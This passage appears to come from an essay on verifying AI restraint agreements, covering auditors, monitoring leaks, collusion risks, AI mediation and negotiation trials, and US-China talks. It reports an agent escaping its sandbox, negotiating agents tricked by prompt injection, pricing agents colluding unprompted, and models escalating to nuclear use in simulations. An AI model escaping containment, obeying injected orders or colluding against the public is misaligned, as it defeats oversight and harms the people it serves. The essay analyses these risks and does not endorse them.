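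A cheat could also feed the auditor forged records, or plant text in the records to manipulate it. Forethought suggests building a system to detect whether its surroundings are real or counterfeit, and measuring how often it succeeds. The auditor would also have to stay inside its sealed computer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that in September OpenAI paused work on its strongest models because an agent had broken out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

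In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI development, from security features built into chips to programmes for whistleblowers. If one failed, another might still detect cheating. But many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been tested against a determined opponent. Forethought agrees that the most valuable uses need more reliability than is available, and would start with legal and financial audits, where a mistake does less harm.

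### Why better analysis can leak more

Daley argues that AI will complicate monitoring as well as improve it, because the systems that spot a forbidden training run can also work out other information from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications, these might reveal when the next model is due or how fast a country could expand its computing in a crisis. A government must also consider that a rival will store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

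These fears contribute to the cycle in which limited access leads to demands for more access, so Daley thinks a technically stronger monitor can sometimes make an agreement harder to reach. He proposes designing the system so that the inspected country can confirm what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but says nobody has shown that these results would hold against a hostile state.

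His warning applies more strongly to regular reports sent to the other government than to an auditor that answers one question and then deletes everything. Repeated yes-or-no answers can still reveal something, but the parties can limit the number of questions. The rivals would spy on each other by other means anyway, so the auditor's leaks matter only as far as they add to what satellites and hackers already supply.

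### What to count

Arms control works best when the parties can count something. Battleships and missile silos stayed roughly as dangerous for years after negotiators counted them. Computing power is easier to observe than most aspects of AI, but the link between it and a model's ability keeps changing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after an agreement limited computation, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have required eight times as much computation when the agreement was signed.

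Daley adds that developers can spread a run across several firms or countries. They can also make a finished model more capable without another training run by letting it reason for longer. He still defends monitoring training computation as a short-term measure, because a large run takes time and may be detected before the model is finished. He wants the parties to revise what they monitor as the technology changes. That would be awkward for a treaty, because each revision would reopen negotiations, and in 1960 the Soviet Union was unwilling even to reopen the experts' findings on underground tests.

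His agreement would also let both countries keep developing AI, with no cap on its ability, but require them to warn each other of large training runs, which might make surprise less damaging. Even this would appeal only to governments that doubt a brief lead would last, because a country that expected to win permanently would have no reason to give its rival notice.

### Collusion and coups

Tools that help people cooperate also help them cooperate against others. Forethought's warning about price-fixing and coups also applies to AI companies, which could collude against the rest of society. Ordinary conspiracies often fail because their members distrust each other. A confidential auditor could reassure them, as it could reassure two governments.

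There is some evidence for the milder danger. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, reports that AI agents setting prices in simulated markets quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Restraint in AI development raises a similar problem, because companies that agree to build more slowly are competitors agreeing to limit what they sell. Competition authorities would have to tell a safety agreement from a cartel, which would be especially hard if the agreement were confidential.

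Forethought replies that somebody will build such tools anyway, so careful people should shape them early. It favours open mediation, which would be of little use to conspirators, and wide access, so that the public can organise against plotters. Wide access helps less against a coup than against a cartel, because a coup may be over before most people hear about it.

### What the trials have found

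The best-known test of an AI mediator involved the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher of public debate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). British volunteers in small groups wrote down their opinions on political questions. The system drafted statements of the group's possible common ground, predicted how each person would rank them and presented the predicted winner. The volunteers criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

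In the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and they tended to agree more with each other afterwards. But they were strangers with little at stake, and nobody had to act on the statement they agreed on. Mediation would be much harder with a government that pretends to agree in order to gain time.

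A more practical trial took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. About 7,900 residents proposed ideas for their county's future online and voted on them more than a million times, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a part of Google, helped summarise the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas won at least 80 per cent support. This suggests that people agree on more than they realise, and that AI can help them find that agreement. The trial is weaker evidence about bargaining, because residents gave up nothing by supporting an idea.

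AI agents have had mixed results as negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then conducted about 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached agreement more often, as warm people do. But some entrants used prompt injection, sending messages that tricked the other side's agent into following new orders. A diplomat who told such an agent the least favourable terms he would accept would run a serious risk that the other side could trick it into revealing them.

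In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested agents that bought and sold on their users' behalf. Many accepted the first reasonable offer, which gave fast sellers a large advantage over good ones. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that different models got very different terms for their users. A state with weaker AI might therefore refuse to negotiate restraint through agents at all. A single neutral mediator would avoid this problem if both sides trusted it.

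In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to cut the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts. They also expect agents to make prices harder to understand and to cause congestion, because people receive too many offers when sending one is free. They conclude that only evidence can settle whether people end up better off.

The models in these trials are now out of date, so newer ones may not make some of the same mistakes. But better models would not necessarily solve a different problem, which *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) describes. In four simulated settings where people shared a resource, the group did worse when each user had a personal agent than when one agent served everybody. As in the village fishery, an agent that works hard for one boat helps that boat catch more from the shared stock. The simulations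 suggest that the hopes of Krier and Obadia depend on somebody also writing rules for the agents, since easier bargaining alone may only help each user pursue private gain.

AI agents may also be poor judges in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had leading models play the heads of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. No lives were at stake, and the scenarios encouraged escalation, so real leaders with AI advisers might behave quite differently. The results still give governments a reason to keep such systems out of decisions that have to be made in minutes.

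### Less time to catch a cheat

AI may shorten the time it takes to detect cheating by reading more satellite images, shipping records and computer logs than human analysts can. But it may also increase what a cheat gains before being caught.

The earlier inequality, d^L ≥ g/(g + h), allowed a lag (L) of two periods when the gain from cheating (g) was 4, the later loss (h) was 1 and d was 0.9. If g rises to 9, the right-hand side rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The left-hand side is 0.81 with a lag of two periods, which is too low, and exactly 0.9 with a lag of one, which is just enough. A monitoring system that halved the lag would therefore only just preserve the existing agreement. To allow a lag of two periods again, the other parties would have to raise the cheat's loss from 1 to a little over 2.1.

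Daley makes the same point without algebra. A monitor that discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to prevent either. He wants chips that report during training, a quick procedure for challenging a suspected violator, and penalties that can rise in steps from closer inspection to loss of access to the other side's market.

It is uncertain how much AI raises the gain from cheating. The gain could be enormous if a small lead helps a developer build the next model sooner and so extend its lead. So far, though, the leading companies have stayed close together, which suggests that rivals catch up quickly and that the gain is more modest. Retaliation is also most useful when developers are close, because a rival only a few months behind can respond by speeding up.

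### Developers try to slow down, late 2026

Two leading AI companies made proposals about restraint on 30 November 2026. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the main stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that the company needed time to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend, and that no incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

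The delay does little to slow AI itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during those weeks.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period between finishing a much stronger model and using it to improve later ones, and said Anthropic would try 14 days as an experiment. The forecasters expect this kind of restraint to do much more:

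| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait, kept up throughout** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60- to 90-day wait for every improvement** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They make sense because a rule that applies to every model slows each round of improvement, while a postponement happens only once.

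The six-week delay matters more as a signal than for its two or three days, because a company bluffing about restraint would be reluctant to give up six weeks of a close race. But rivals could use the time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of leading the field to set a good example, because staying in front also pushes competitors to move faster.

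In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies mainly on people to check compliance. He wants every leading company to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to on-site inspectors. An American company can use contracts and courts to protect its secrets from them, but these would not protect a Chinese laboratory's secrets from American inspectors.

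OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when they can show adequate safeguards. It argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, which is the usual argument for collective restraint. But Constantin points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, say who would check compliance or describe a penalty.

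OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the yardstick a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would be a score that no model may go below.

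On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. Similarly, after the 1922 treaty the navies stopped building battleships and competed in cruisers, whose numbers it had not limited.

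Companies normally want to inflate their models' benchmark scores, but a company close to a cap would want to lower them. Checking the score would at least be simple with a sealed computer. The company would load its secret model, a neutral body would load text that no model had seen, and only the score would come out. Somebody would still have to make sure that the company had submitted its best model.

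### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. According to Amodei, American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making AI safe will probably take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, and so will need a deal with China. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause research first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious. In July the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

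The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts side by side. Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while Beijing calls it AI. Both texts promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents, but these commitments fall far short of a limit on AI.

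In October the United States and China were discussing whether to make AI cooperation an outcome of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Scott Bessent as saying on 11 November that the dialogue had begun.

The form of a limit may matter more to these talks than the quality of the monitoring. A freeze at present levels would keep China in second place, which Salib thinks it will never accept. The Soviet Union refused the freeze Johnson proposed in 1964, when it was far behind. A common ceiling slightly above the best American models would let China catch up. Beijing might like that, but Washington would be giving up its lead, which restrictions on chips are meant to preserve.

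American voters might accept slower AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents would still want to slow down if China caught up.
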